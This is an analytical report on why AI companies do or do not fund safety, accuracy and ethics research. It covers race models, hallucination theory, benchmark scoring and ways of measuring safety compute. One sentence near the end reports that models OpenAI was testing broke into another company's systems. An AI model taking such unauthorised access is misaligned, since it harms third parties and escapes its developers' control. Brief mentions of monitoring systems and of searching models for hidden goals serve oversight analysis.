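An earlier model by one of the three economists, in *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), gives a different result for the number of firms. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and additional competitors make every firm less reckless. Because the models conflict, a regulator can learn little about companies' incentives from counting the companies in a market.

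In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, and a leader may pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder if a firm can hide new capabilities until release, because the firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

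This is the most encouraging of the models, but it applies to a narrow set of harms. The firms hold back because the disaster would ruin them too. A biased hiring tool doesn't threaten its seller's existence, let alone its competitor's, so the seller has no similar reason to hold back. The firms in the model also can't pay to speed up safety research, so the model can explain why a company would wait for the results of such research, but not how much of it the company would fund.

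Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two motives for racing. Companies want the prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In an illustrative scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, this would take 69 months. The prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, compared with the common rule, if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%. These percentages depend heavily on assumptions, because Gan sets the strength of the contest to match the scenario's racing speed.

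Gan also finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so a lone promise achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Another of Gan's results is that if every company published its capability findings immediately, the copying that discourages firms from doing research would also end the race, because nobody could get ahead. Real companies are far from this ideal because they publish late and keep a good deal secret.

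### Customers, courts and recruits

Companies also have commercial reasons to fund the research, and business customers probably provide the strongest. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Anthropic's models more secure. Many business customers also thought that users would have more trouble getting Anthropic's models to reveal company secrets or produce hate speech. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, ahead of OpenAI's 25%. OpenAI disputes the figures.

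Safety was only part of Anthropic's appeal, and Kahn attributes the company's success largely to better performance on tasks such as coding. The design software company Figma, for example, chose Anthropic's model for one product because it wrote better code. Price also matters, and an IBM executive said that a product built only on Anthropic's models would probably have cost too much. Nobody has compared customers' choices between models that differ in safety but match in skill and price, so it isn't clear how much extra they would pay for safety alone. Customers also pay mainly to protect themselves. A bank that worries about leaked secrets may care much less about the people whose loan applications it rejects. Customers should care most about errors that hurt them directly, such as hallucinations, which are therefore a good test of how well these incentives work.

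Liability can cost enough to concern a company's board. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over its use of pirated books, and Kahn writes that losing in court might have bankrupted the company. Other developers now have a reason to check where their training data comes from. But those authors knew which books were theirs and could sue together, whereas a job applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn that a model was involved.

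Liability also works poorly for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion risks causing $100 billion of damage, the threat of lawsuits makes it consider at most a tenth of the harm. Insurance would help victims but could make the company less careful. Arrow pointed out that fire insurance likewise weakens an owner's motive to prevent fires.

Recruitment gives companies another reason to take ethics seriously. AI scientists are scarce, and many of them want employers to develop AI responsibly. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected published AI principles from 2018 to 2022 for over 8,700 firms and compared them with the firms' job advertisements, papers and patents. A one-unit increase in a firm's advertisements for AI research jobs was associated with 22% higher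 odds of having published principles, and a one-unit increase in collaboration with university researchers was associated with 28% higher odds.

General awareness of AI's risks could also explain these patterns, since firms that work on AI know more about its problems. To check this, Ahmed and Jia also looked at patents and found that firms with more AI patents were no more likely to have principles, although their inventors also face the technology's risks. This fits the idea that scientists are the ones asking for principles but doesn't prove it, because firms that hire researchers may differ in other ways.

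The larger problem is that principles cost almost nothing to publish. Ahmed and Jia found only 125 sets, and these were very much alike. Many firms cut their AI ethics teams when they laid off staff, which suggests that publishing principles doesn't always lead a company to keep funding the work. Employees have sometimes forced companies to make more costly choices, but they can do this only while they are hard to replace. In October 2018, after staff had protested against an earlier military project, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with its new AI principles.

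### When safety work does not slow a company down

The race models mostly rest on the assumption that working on safety slows a company down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of precaution lowers a team's score by one unit. Askell and colleagues make a milder assumption in a footnote, that responsible development may contribute to speed but less than other investments would.

The assumption is reasonable for tests that could stop a release, because rivals can sell while the company waits for the results. Ahmed and Jia cite Google, where internal concerns about ethics delayed a competitor to ChatGPT and lost the company an early lead. Google is still one of the largest frontier developers despite the delay.

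Research on accuracy and ethics does not always slow product development. Some of it makes the product better, as training on human ratings did. A check can also save time if skipping it would lead to a botched launch, since withdrawing and repairing a product may take longer than the check. A year-long study of how a chatbot affects its users' relationships uses money and staff, but the company can release its next model before the study ends.

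Being first may not be worth much either. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci argue in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that some firms may even wait too long because they want to learn from their rivals' experiments. Choi and colleagues expect premature launches when being first brings an advantage, and more of them when the companies' technologies are similar.

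A company that argues that safety work helps it move faster may well be right about part of its safety budget. But if the work pays for itself, the company would fund it anyway, and the argument doesn't apply to projects that don't pay for themselves.

### A test for a single project

One can roughly judge whether a company will fund a project unprompted by asking who gains from it, whether rivals can copy the result, whether it delays a release, and whether anyone would notice if the company dropped it. The answers below are judgements about typical cases and could differ for a particular company.

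| Project | Who gains | Can rivals copy it? | Does it delay a release? | Who would notice its absence? | Likely to get money unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing invented citations in a legal assistant | Paying customers | Partly | Rarely | Lawyers, within weeks | Yes |
| Preventing leaks of customers' secrets | Paying customers | Partly | Sometimes | Customers, after the first leak | Yes |
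| Testing a hiring tool for bias | Mostly job applicants | Easily, if published | A little | Almost nobody without an audit or a lawsuit | Only a little |
| Searching a new model for hidden goals | Everyone, including rivals | Yes, if published | Often | Nobody, until something goes wrong | Some, depending on staff and leaders |
| Studying users' wellbeing over several years | Users and their families | Yes, if published | No | A few researchers | A small team at most |

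Whether a company has reason to fund research usually depends more on who gains from the result than on whether rivals can copy it. A company that sells a hiring tool can keep its test for bias secret, but that won't make job applicants pay for the test. The company's incentive can change quickly if bias becomes easier to see. If a law required employers to publish rejection rates by ethnic group, they would soon ask the seller about bias, and the test would become part of selling the tool.

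A board member can ask a manager what the company would lose within a year if it cancelled a research project. If the manager names a large customer or a likely lawsuit, the project's funding is probably safe. If the manager names the company's reputation, the board member should ask who would find out about the cancellation.

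## Testing the incentives on accuracy research

Accuracy research helps AI companies' paying customers, so companies that neglect it are unlikely to do better on research that mostly helps other people, such as rejected job applicants. Outsiders can use hallucination to test whether companies neglect accuracy research, because researchers have a theory of why models keep hallucinating and an independent firm publishes how often the leading ones do.

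### Why models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper's explanation of such errors begins with pretraining.

Pretraining leads to such errors even if the training text contains none. A pretrained model gives every possible statement a probability, so researchers can also use it as a judge, by treating statements above a certain probability as true and the rest as false. Suppose they test the judge on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model considers that statement fairly likely and will sometimes produce it. Rejecting true statements leads to errors too. The model has learned how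 often unlikely-looking statements occur in real text, so it produces some of its own, and nearly all the ones available to it are false. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. For a birthday, *V*/*E* is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates. Pretraining keeps δ small. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will generate a lot of false ones.

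Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. For such facts, the share that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough minimum for the error rate. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about a fifth. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often.

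Some errors have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, partly because language models process chunks of text rather than individual letters. A related model got the right answer by spelling the word out first, so correcting this error took a better method rather than more facts.

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that answers only from a stored list or a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Companies could train their models to abstain in the same way after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for companies' failure to do so more thoroughly.

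### How tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 40% sure of its answer therefore earns 0.4 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average, so abstaining is better. In general, a model with confidence *p* that faces a penalty *L* earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants answers only above confidence *t* should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%.

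The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The average scores below follow from the paper's percentages.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Average score if errors cost nothing | 0.24 | 0.22 |
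| Average score if errors cost 1 point | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Average score if errors cost 3 points | −2.01 | −0.56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher under ordinary marking, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, a program that never answered would score higher than both models.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested whether this marking would discourage a company from adopting a known fix. Four leading models answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers given here come from subtracting one of the paper's published scores from another.

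| | Right, without and with the fix | Wrong, without and with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points, but its error rate fell by 30. Most customers would probably prefer this, but a company that reports only accuracy would seem to have made its model worse. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for wrong answers in the question, the fix raised every model's score at every penalty, though at a penalty of zero they adapted it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. They want the popular tests to state their penalties in the question too, because one extra test for hallucination can't outweigh many that reward guessing.

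The argument is convincing about the direction of the incentive but includes no estimate of its size. Nobody has trained two otherwise identical frontier models, one towards ordinary tests and one towards tests that penalise errors, and published the difference. The argument is also convenient for OpenAI, because much of the blame falls on other people's tests. A company can penalise errors in its own training whatever the public tests do. Having a model answer twice and compare the answers also takes more than twice the compute, which gives a company a reason unrelated to tests to avoid that fix.

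### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same reason as Kalai and colleagues, that marking without penalties encourages models "(and the labs training them)" to attempt every question. Stanford HAI took its range of 22% to 94% from this test. These are the firm's figures from autumn 2026:

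| Model | Company | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and those for the other models are from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

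GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%. By the same measure, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 33%, although they answered about the same number of questions correctly.

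A model that knows very little can therefore have a low rate, and one that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In a September 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The reverse also happens. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, is therefore 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. An imaginary model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% would give 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. If a right answer earns one point, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than the imaginary model as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about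 1.8 points. A student with a quiz to finish might well prefer Claude Fable 5.2, but a pharmacist checking doses should prefer the imaginary model.

The table also isn't a ranking of research budgets, because a customer can apparently change a model's rate a good deal by choosing a different setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, but Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% at medium effort. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, since Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October. The spread does show that a frontier company can build a model that rarely guesses, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't blame their higher rates on a limit that every company faces.

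### Whether buyers choose on accuracy

Businesses worry about AI errors. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders outside China, and the share who considered inaccuracy a relevant risk rose from 60% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, higher than for any other risk, including cybersecurity. The share actively working to reduce it rose from 55% to 71%. Over the same year, the share who considered equity and fairness a relevant risk fell from 34% to 30%, and the share working on it fell from 29% to 22%. We would expect this pattern if customers care mostly about the errors that hurt them.

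A company can worry about AI errors without choosing its supplier for accuracy. If it is "mitigating" inaccuracy, it may be paying staff to check the answers of a model it bought for its low price or coding ability. As with safety, nobody has measured how much extra buyers would pay for accuracy alone. Consumers may care about accuracy less than businesses do. The flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows that pleasing answers can compete with true ones.

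Sellers' behaviour gives some mixed, indirect evidence of how much buyers care about accuracy. Stanford HAI found that developers of leading models almost always published their scores on tests of general ability but rarely on tests such as SimpleQA. If many buyers had demanded scores on the latter, more developers would presumably have published them. By September 2026, however, OpenAI was advertising a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra at its launch, evidently because it thought buyers would care. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the rate was 4.2% in early archived copies of the announcement and 2% in a copy from about two hours later, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Buyers could hardly have relied on rates that changed so much so quickly. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so that the numbers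 were its best estimate.

The legal market may be further along. A test that Artificial Analysis developed with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. Lawyers have an unusually strong reason to ask for accuracy because they can face sanctions for citing invented cases.

A model can top general rankings while guessing a lot. GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's overall index in spring 2026, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* noted that it was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently.

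### What has changed since 2025

That index has moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know", and added AA-Omniscience. In June 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counted for 8% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 4%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now weights them at 10% and 5%.

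For example, a model that gets 50 of 100 AA-Omniscience questions right and 25 wrong, and leaves 25 unanswered, earns 5 index points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination, or 7.5 in total. If it guesses on 10 of the unanswered questions and gets half of them right, its accuracy points rise to 5.5. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 50% to 67%, which reduces its points for avoiding hallucination to 1.7 and its total to 7.2. AA-Omniscience therefore discourages these guesses. HLE-Diamond, which makes up another 10% of the index, counts only right answers, so guessing with the same success there would add 0.5 points. That is more than the 0.3 lost on AA-Omniscience, so a model that guesses on both tests still gains overall.

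Companies' newer models also have lower hallucination rates. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model's rate was 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro. Stanford HAI gives 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro must have been at about 88%. Gemini 4 Argon is now at 4%. OpenAI went from 89% with GPT-5.4 to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic from 61% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% with Claude Opus 5.5. The questions were revised, which makes these comparisons inexact, but the revisions probably explain little of a fall as large as Google's. Google probably trained its models deliberately to abstain, though the scores don't show what it did or how much it spent.

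### Why errors remain

Models may still make errors because the problem is hard, because companies choose to have them answer more questions, or because companies do too little research.

The problem is hard in some respects, since no amount of research will teach a model a birthday that nobody wrote down. But the theorems about unavoidable errors apply to pretrained models, and some define a hallucination more broadly than customers would. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, and many such statements are true. Google's results suggest that teaching a model to abstain is not especially hard. It is harder to teach it to abstain only when it would have been wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told their four models that an error would lose them 3 or 9 points,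 the models abstained more often, but without the fix all four were still so overconfident that they scored below zero.

The best explanation for the differences between companies is that some choose to have their models answer more questions. OpenAI can't have been unaware of the problem, because its own researchers described it and a remedy in September 2025. Yet 14 months later, its best model still guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The choice may be defensible for users who are brainstorming or can check the answers, because a bad guess does them little harm. Artificial Analysis itself accepts that attempts that might fail are useful in programming. The choice is harder to defend for users who can't check, and a company that sells one model to both groups has to make it less cautious than some of them need or let users adjust how cautious it is.

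Too little research is the hardest explanation for outsiders to confirm or rule out. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 57% in an April 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, 67% in September and 79% on the revised test, which is harder for most models. A model that knows more needs to guess less often. Much of that gain probably came from capability research, which companies would have funded anyway, so fewer errors don't prove that a company funds accuracy research specifically.

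More caution and better judgement affect the results differently, though. If o4-mini had refused half of the SimpleQA questions at random, it would have got about 12% right. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini refused 52% and still got 22% right, so it was at least better than chance at picking which questions to refuse. It might still be no better than o4-mini would have been with stronger encouragement to abstain, which OpenAI's comparison doesn't test. A board member or a large customer could ask a company to run its old and new models on the same questions, with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for wrong answers. If the new model gets more answers right for the same number of wrong ones, it has improved. If it gives fewer wrong answers but gets no more right than the old model would at that number of wrong ones, the company has only made it more cautious, which may be worth doing but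 takes very little research.

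## Measuring what a company spends

Test scores can't show how much a company spends on accuracy research, let alone on ethics or safety. This spending is hard to measure because a company can truthfully give several very different figures for the same research.

### Setting up the count

To measure what a company spends, an analyst first decides which projects count. The analyst then chooses a unit (people, money or compute), a period, and a denominator, which is the total of which the research is a share. The last step is to check whether anything has been counted twice.

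Suppose a company employs 500 researchers, who cost $1 million each a year, and spends $4.5 billion a year on research compute. Its safety team has 75 people and uses $225 million of that compute. The company spends $10 billion a year in total, including the cost of serving customers.

| Measure | Safety | Total | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 75 people | 500 people | 15% |
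| Research compute | $225 million | $4.5 billion | 5% |
| Research staff and compute | $300 million | $5 billion | 6% |
| All spending | $300 million | $10 billion | 3% |

The company will probably advertise the 15%, and its critics will quote the 3%. The best unit depends on the research. A team that interviews users about their relationships needs almost no compute, so its share of compute would be close to zero even if the team were large. Headcount is the worse guide for work that involves retraining big models, because ten people without chips can't do much of it.

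Spending figures cover both staff and chips, but they are hard to compare across companies. A company that owns its chips spreads their cost over several years, while one that rents them also pays for the cloud company's profit. Some frontier companies mostly rent, so Epoch AI estimates the compute each developer uses, which can differ from the compute it owns.

Double counting is easy to miss when adding up a company's figures. A researcher who splits the week between two teams can appear in both headcounts. A company that gives computing credits to outside safety researchers might list the credits once as a donation and again as safety compute. The same training run might appear in both an accuracy budget and a safety budget.

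### Keeping a log of compute

Compute is the easiest unit to log automatically. Dean and Larsen propose a database that records every job's chip-hours, chip type and time, and the person responsible. For research jobs, it also includes the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the database identifies the agent so that the company can trace the work to a team.

The company then has to convert its chip-hours to a single unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. Suppose a safety team uses 100 hours on old chips while capability teams use 900 hours on chips that are three times as fast. Safety gets 10% of the chip-hours but only 3.6% of the computing. A company that gives its newest chips to capability teams would overstate safety's share by reporting unconverted chip-hours.

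At any given time, some chips are idle because they are spares, have broken down or have just arrived. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, 7% of compute is idle, and research with minimal effects on capabilities takes 4% of the total. That 4% is equal to 4.3% of the compute in use and 5.9% of research compute, since all research together takes 68% of the total.

### Anthropic's 6%

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic published an estimate on 17 September 2026 that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. The estimate is one of three measurements. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the other two cover how much of the research is done by AI itself and how well people oversee the company's AI agents.

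In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) writes that Anthropic published the metrics days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic tracks compute because the way developers allocate it shows where they are putting their effort, and because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The second reason is plausible, since an outsider can check chip deliveries and electricity use more easily than what a few hundred researchers are working on.

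It isn't clear whether Anthropic had more reason to report a high safety share or a low one. A high share would have made the company look responsible, but a low one fits its argument that companies under competitive pressure need to slow down together.

The estimate relies on what Gan describes as best-effort labels. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool, which it plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it had no existing account of safety compute. Because the safety share is small, small labelling errors can change it a lot. If 3% of the compute Anthropic labelled as other work was really safety work, the true share was almost 9%. If a third of the compute it labelled as safety was really ordinary product work, the true share was 4%.

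The 6% is safety's share of Anthropic's research and development compute, so it excludes compute used to serve customers. It includes accuracy and ethics research only where Anthropic labelled that work as safety, so readers can't use it to judge how much the company spends on studying bias or privacy. It also leaves out staff. Anthropic says safety research needs relatively little compute, so safety's share of its researchers may well be higher than 6%.

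A week is also about 2% of a year, and a single week can't show whether the share is rising or falling. Anthropic presents its numbers as a snapshot and expects them to shift if companies agree to slow down. It chose the week itself and published the result two months later, though if it had chosen a week to look good, the share would presumably have been higher than 6%. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants third-party auditors to verify regular reports from every frontier company.

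### The nearest figure from OpenAI

OpenAI has published a number that looks similar but measures something else. In August 2026 it announced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers.

Converting the 20% into a share of all compute requires knowing how much work the system covers. If the covered work took 10 of every 100 chip-hours, monitoring would add 2 more, and if it took 50, monitoring would add 10. The 20% also includes only the compute used to run the system, not the research that produced it.

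This number is an addition to the cost of particular jobs, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20% of a fixed amount of compute. Neither can be compared with Anthropic's 6% in a table of safety budgets.

Outsiders can partly fill the gap for the other frontier companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* announced estimates of the compute used by each of the five largest developers. The estimates combine research, training and running finished models. They are a reasonable denominator for calculating safety research's share, but the figure for safety research still has to come from the company.

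### From research compute to all compute

Gan writes that one frontier company's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. The company is Anthropic, and the accounts are in the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. The 73% and the 6% therefore describe the same company, and it is tempting to multiply them. If everything outside paying customers were research, safety's share of all compute would be

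0.06 × 0.73 = 0.044, or about 4.4%.

The result is rough, mainly because the 73% includes free use of Anthropic's models and the company's own internal use, as well as research. If those uses took 13 percentage points, research would have 60% of compute and safety 3.6%. If they took 23 points, safety would have 3%. The result could also be too low, because 73% is a minimum. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending, and perhaps less.

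The two numbers also differ in units and period, since the 73% is a share of dollars over the first half of 2026, while the 6% is a share of compute in one week of July. If safety researchers tend to use cheaper chips, their share of the money would be lower than their share of the chip-hours. So the most one can say is that safety work probably took between 3% and 5% of Anthropic's compute that week, provided that Anthropic's labels were about right.

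Safety's share of all compute can also change while its share of research compute stays the same. In 2025, at least 62% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that had been research, and safety had received 6% of it, safety would have had 3.7% of the total. The rise from 3.7% to 4.4% would then come entirely from a drop in the share used to serve paying customers, but a company could still present it as a growing commitment to safety.

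A small share of a frontier company's compute can be a large sum compared with what others in the field spend. According to Gan, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Applying the 4.4% share to that expense gives a rough guess of $240 million for safety compute that quarter, more than 20 times the whole AI Safety Fund.

### What company accounts leave out

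Financial filings are more reliable than most company statements because executives face legal penalties for misleading investors. But the filings categorize costs for investors, who mostly want to know whether the business makes money. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development cost, but not how much of it went to making models safer rather than stronger. Gan concludes that AI companies don't yet keep the accounts that an audit of safety compute would need.

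Gan cites outside estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. These figures cover all research, so they don't show how much went to safety. They do show how quickly research's share of compute can change. If safety had received a steady 6% of OpenAI's research compute, its share of all compute would have fallen from 4.5% to 3% in a year.

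Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to listed companies, which report research and development spending for the whole group. These totals include work on phones, advertising systems and much else, so the share spent on safety would be too small to be meaningful.

Accounts also omit some of the largest costs of being careful. According to its registration statement, Anthropic has postponed some launches and initially restricted who could use some models so that its safety measures could catch up. The sales it lost aren't recorded as spending. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. A delay like this may cost a company far more than its safety team does in a month. But delaying a product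 isn't research, so the cost shouldn't count as research funding.

Readers should also consider whom a document is for. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down its "willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the filing and tries to sound like a normal company. If this is right, an investor and a regulator could get quite different ideas of the company's priorities from its documents. But this is a commentator's reading of the tone, and it doesn't show that any number in the filing is wrong.

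Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. These are promises to pay over several years, so they are the wrong denominator for one year's research spending and would make almost any safety budget look trivial.

### Counting people

When a company doesn't publish its compute figures, an outsider can estimate its headcount instead by counting job titles on professional networking sites, paper authors or job advertisements. All three counts can be wrong, because many researchers have general titles such as "member of technical staff", some never publish, and an advertisement doesn't show whether the company hired anyone.

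Olson (2026) reports in the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She compares the investment in safety jobs to "a rounding error" next to the money for making systems more powerful. She bases this on what she calls a rough estimate of the companies' staffing. A large airliner carries perhaps 300 to 500 passengers, so this would mean hundreds of people, not thousands.

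Anthropic says that hundreds of its own employees work to safeguard against AI's risks, which could be nearly enough people to fill the plane without counting anyone from OpenAI. Both claims may be true, because safeguarding can include investigating misuse, enforcing the rules for users and protecting the company's computers. A count of researchers would leave out most of the people who do that work. A journalist could settle much of this by asking Anthropic how many of those hundreds of employees spend most of their time producing new findings or methods, and how many researchers it employs in total.

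Headcounts are also becoming less informative because AI agents do a growing share of research. Wheatley describes agents that delegate dozens of tasks to other agents. Two ten-person teams could do very different amounts of work if one had much more compute for its agents. A company could double its capability work without hiring anyone, and safety's share of the staff would stay the same.

Spending is even harder to measure at firms that use AI but don't build it. The Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey counted the firms working to reduce each risk, so a bank where one manager checks a chatbot's answers counts as much as a bank with a laboratory. Even complete budgets would contain little research in the sense used for frontier companies, because most of these firms buy a finished model. They test it on their own documents, train staff to check its output and perhaps pay a lawyer to review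 it. A hospital that spends heavily on checking an AI system's advice may protect its patients well without funding any research.

For a firm like this, it makes more sense to compare spending with the number of decisions the system affects. If a lender's model scores a million applications a year and the lender spends $50,000 on testing it for bias, that is five cents an application. A board can understand this figure, and it will fall if the lender uses the system for more applicants without spending more on tests, but it doesn't show whether the testing is any good.

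### Sorting work with two purposes

All of these figures depend on how a company classifies work that makes a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield have tried to write a rule for such cases in order to limit the compute that companies use for capabilities work. They want a definition that passes three tests. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The restriction should still work if companies rename or adjust their projects to escape it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how much the project helps.

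Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work passes all three tests. They reject this simple definition because they think companies should be able to spend the compute they can't use for capabilities on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. So they exclude some kinds of work, including narrow safety activities and narrow product development. They would consider dropping these two exclusions if officials found the rule too hard to apply.

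Westover and Sheffield err on the side of counting work as capability work, so their total for safety is a minimum. They also treat work that needs little computing as negligible. That is sensible if the goal is to limit compute, but much ethics research needs little computing, so a company could close the whole team that studies effects on users without changing the result.

A company that wants to look responsible would instead count anything that helps safety at all as safety spending. This broad count can give a very different answer from a narrow count of the same company. In this invented example, the narrow count follows Dean and Larsen's rule that a project counts as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities.

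| Work | Share of research compute | In the narrow count of safety? | In the wide count of safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching models for hidden goals | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching a model to admit ignorance | 4% | No | Yes |
| Training on human ratings | 8% | No | Yes |
| Other training and experiments | 85% | No | No |
| Total counted as safety | | 3% | 15% |

It is probably best to ask for both totals. If a company reports 3% and 15%, readers learn that most of the work it might call safety also improves the product, and that the company would have reason to fund much of it anyway. If it reports only one total, readers should ask which kind of count it is, and they should ask the same about Anthropic's 6%.

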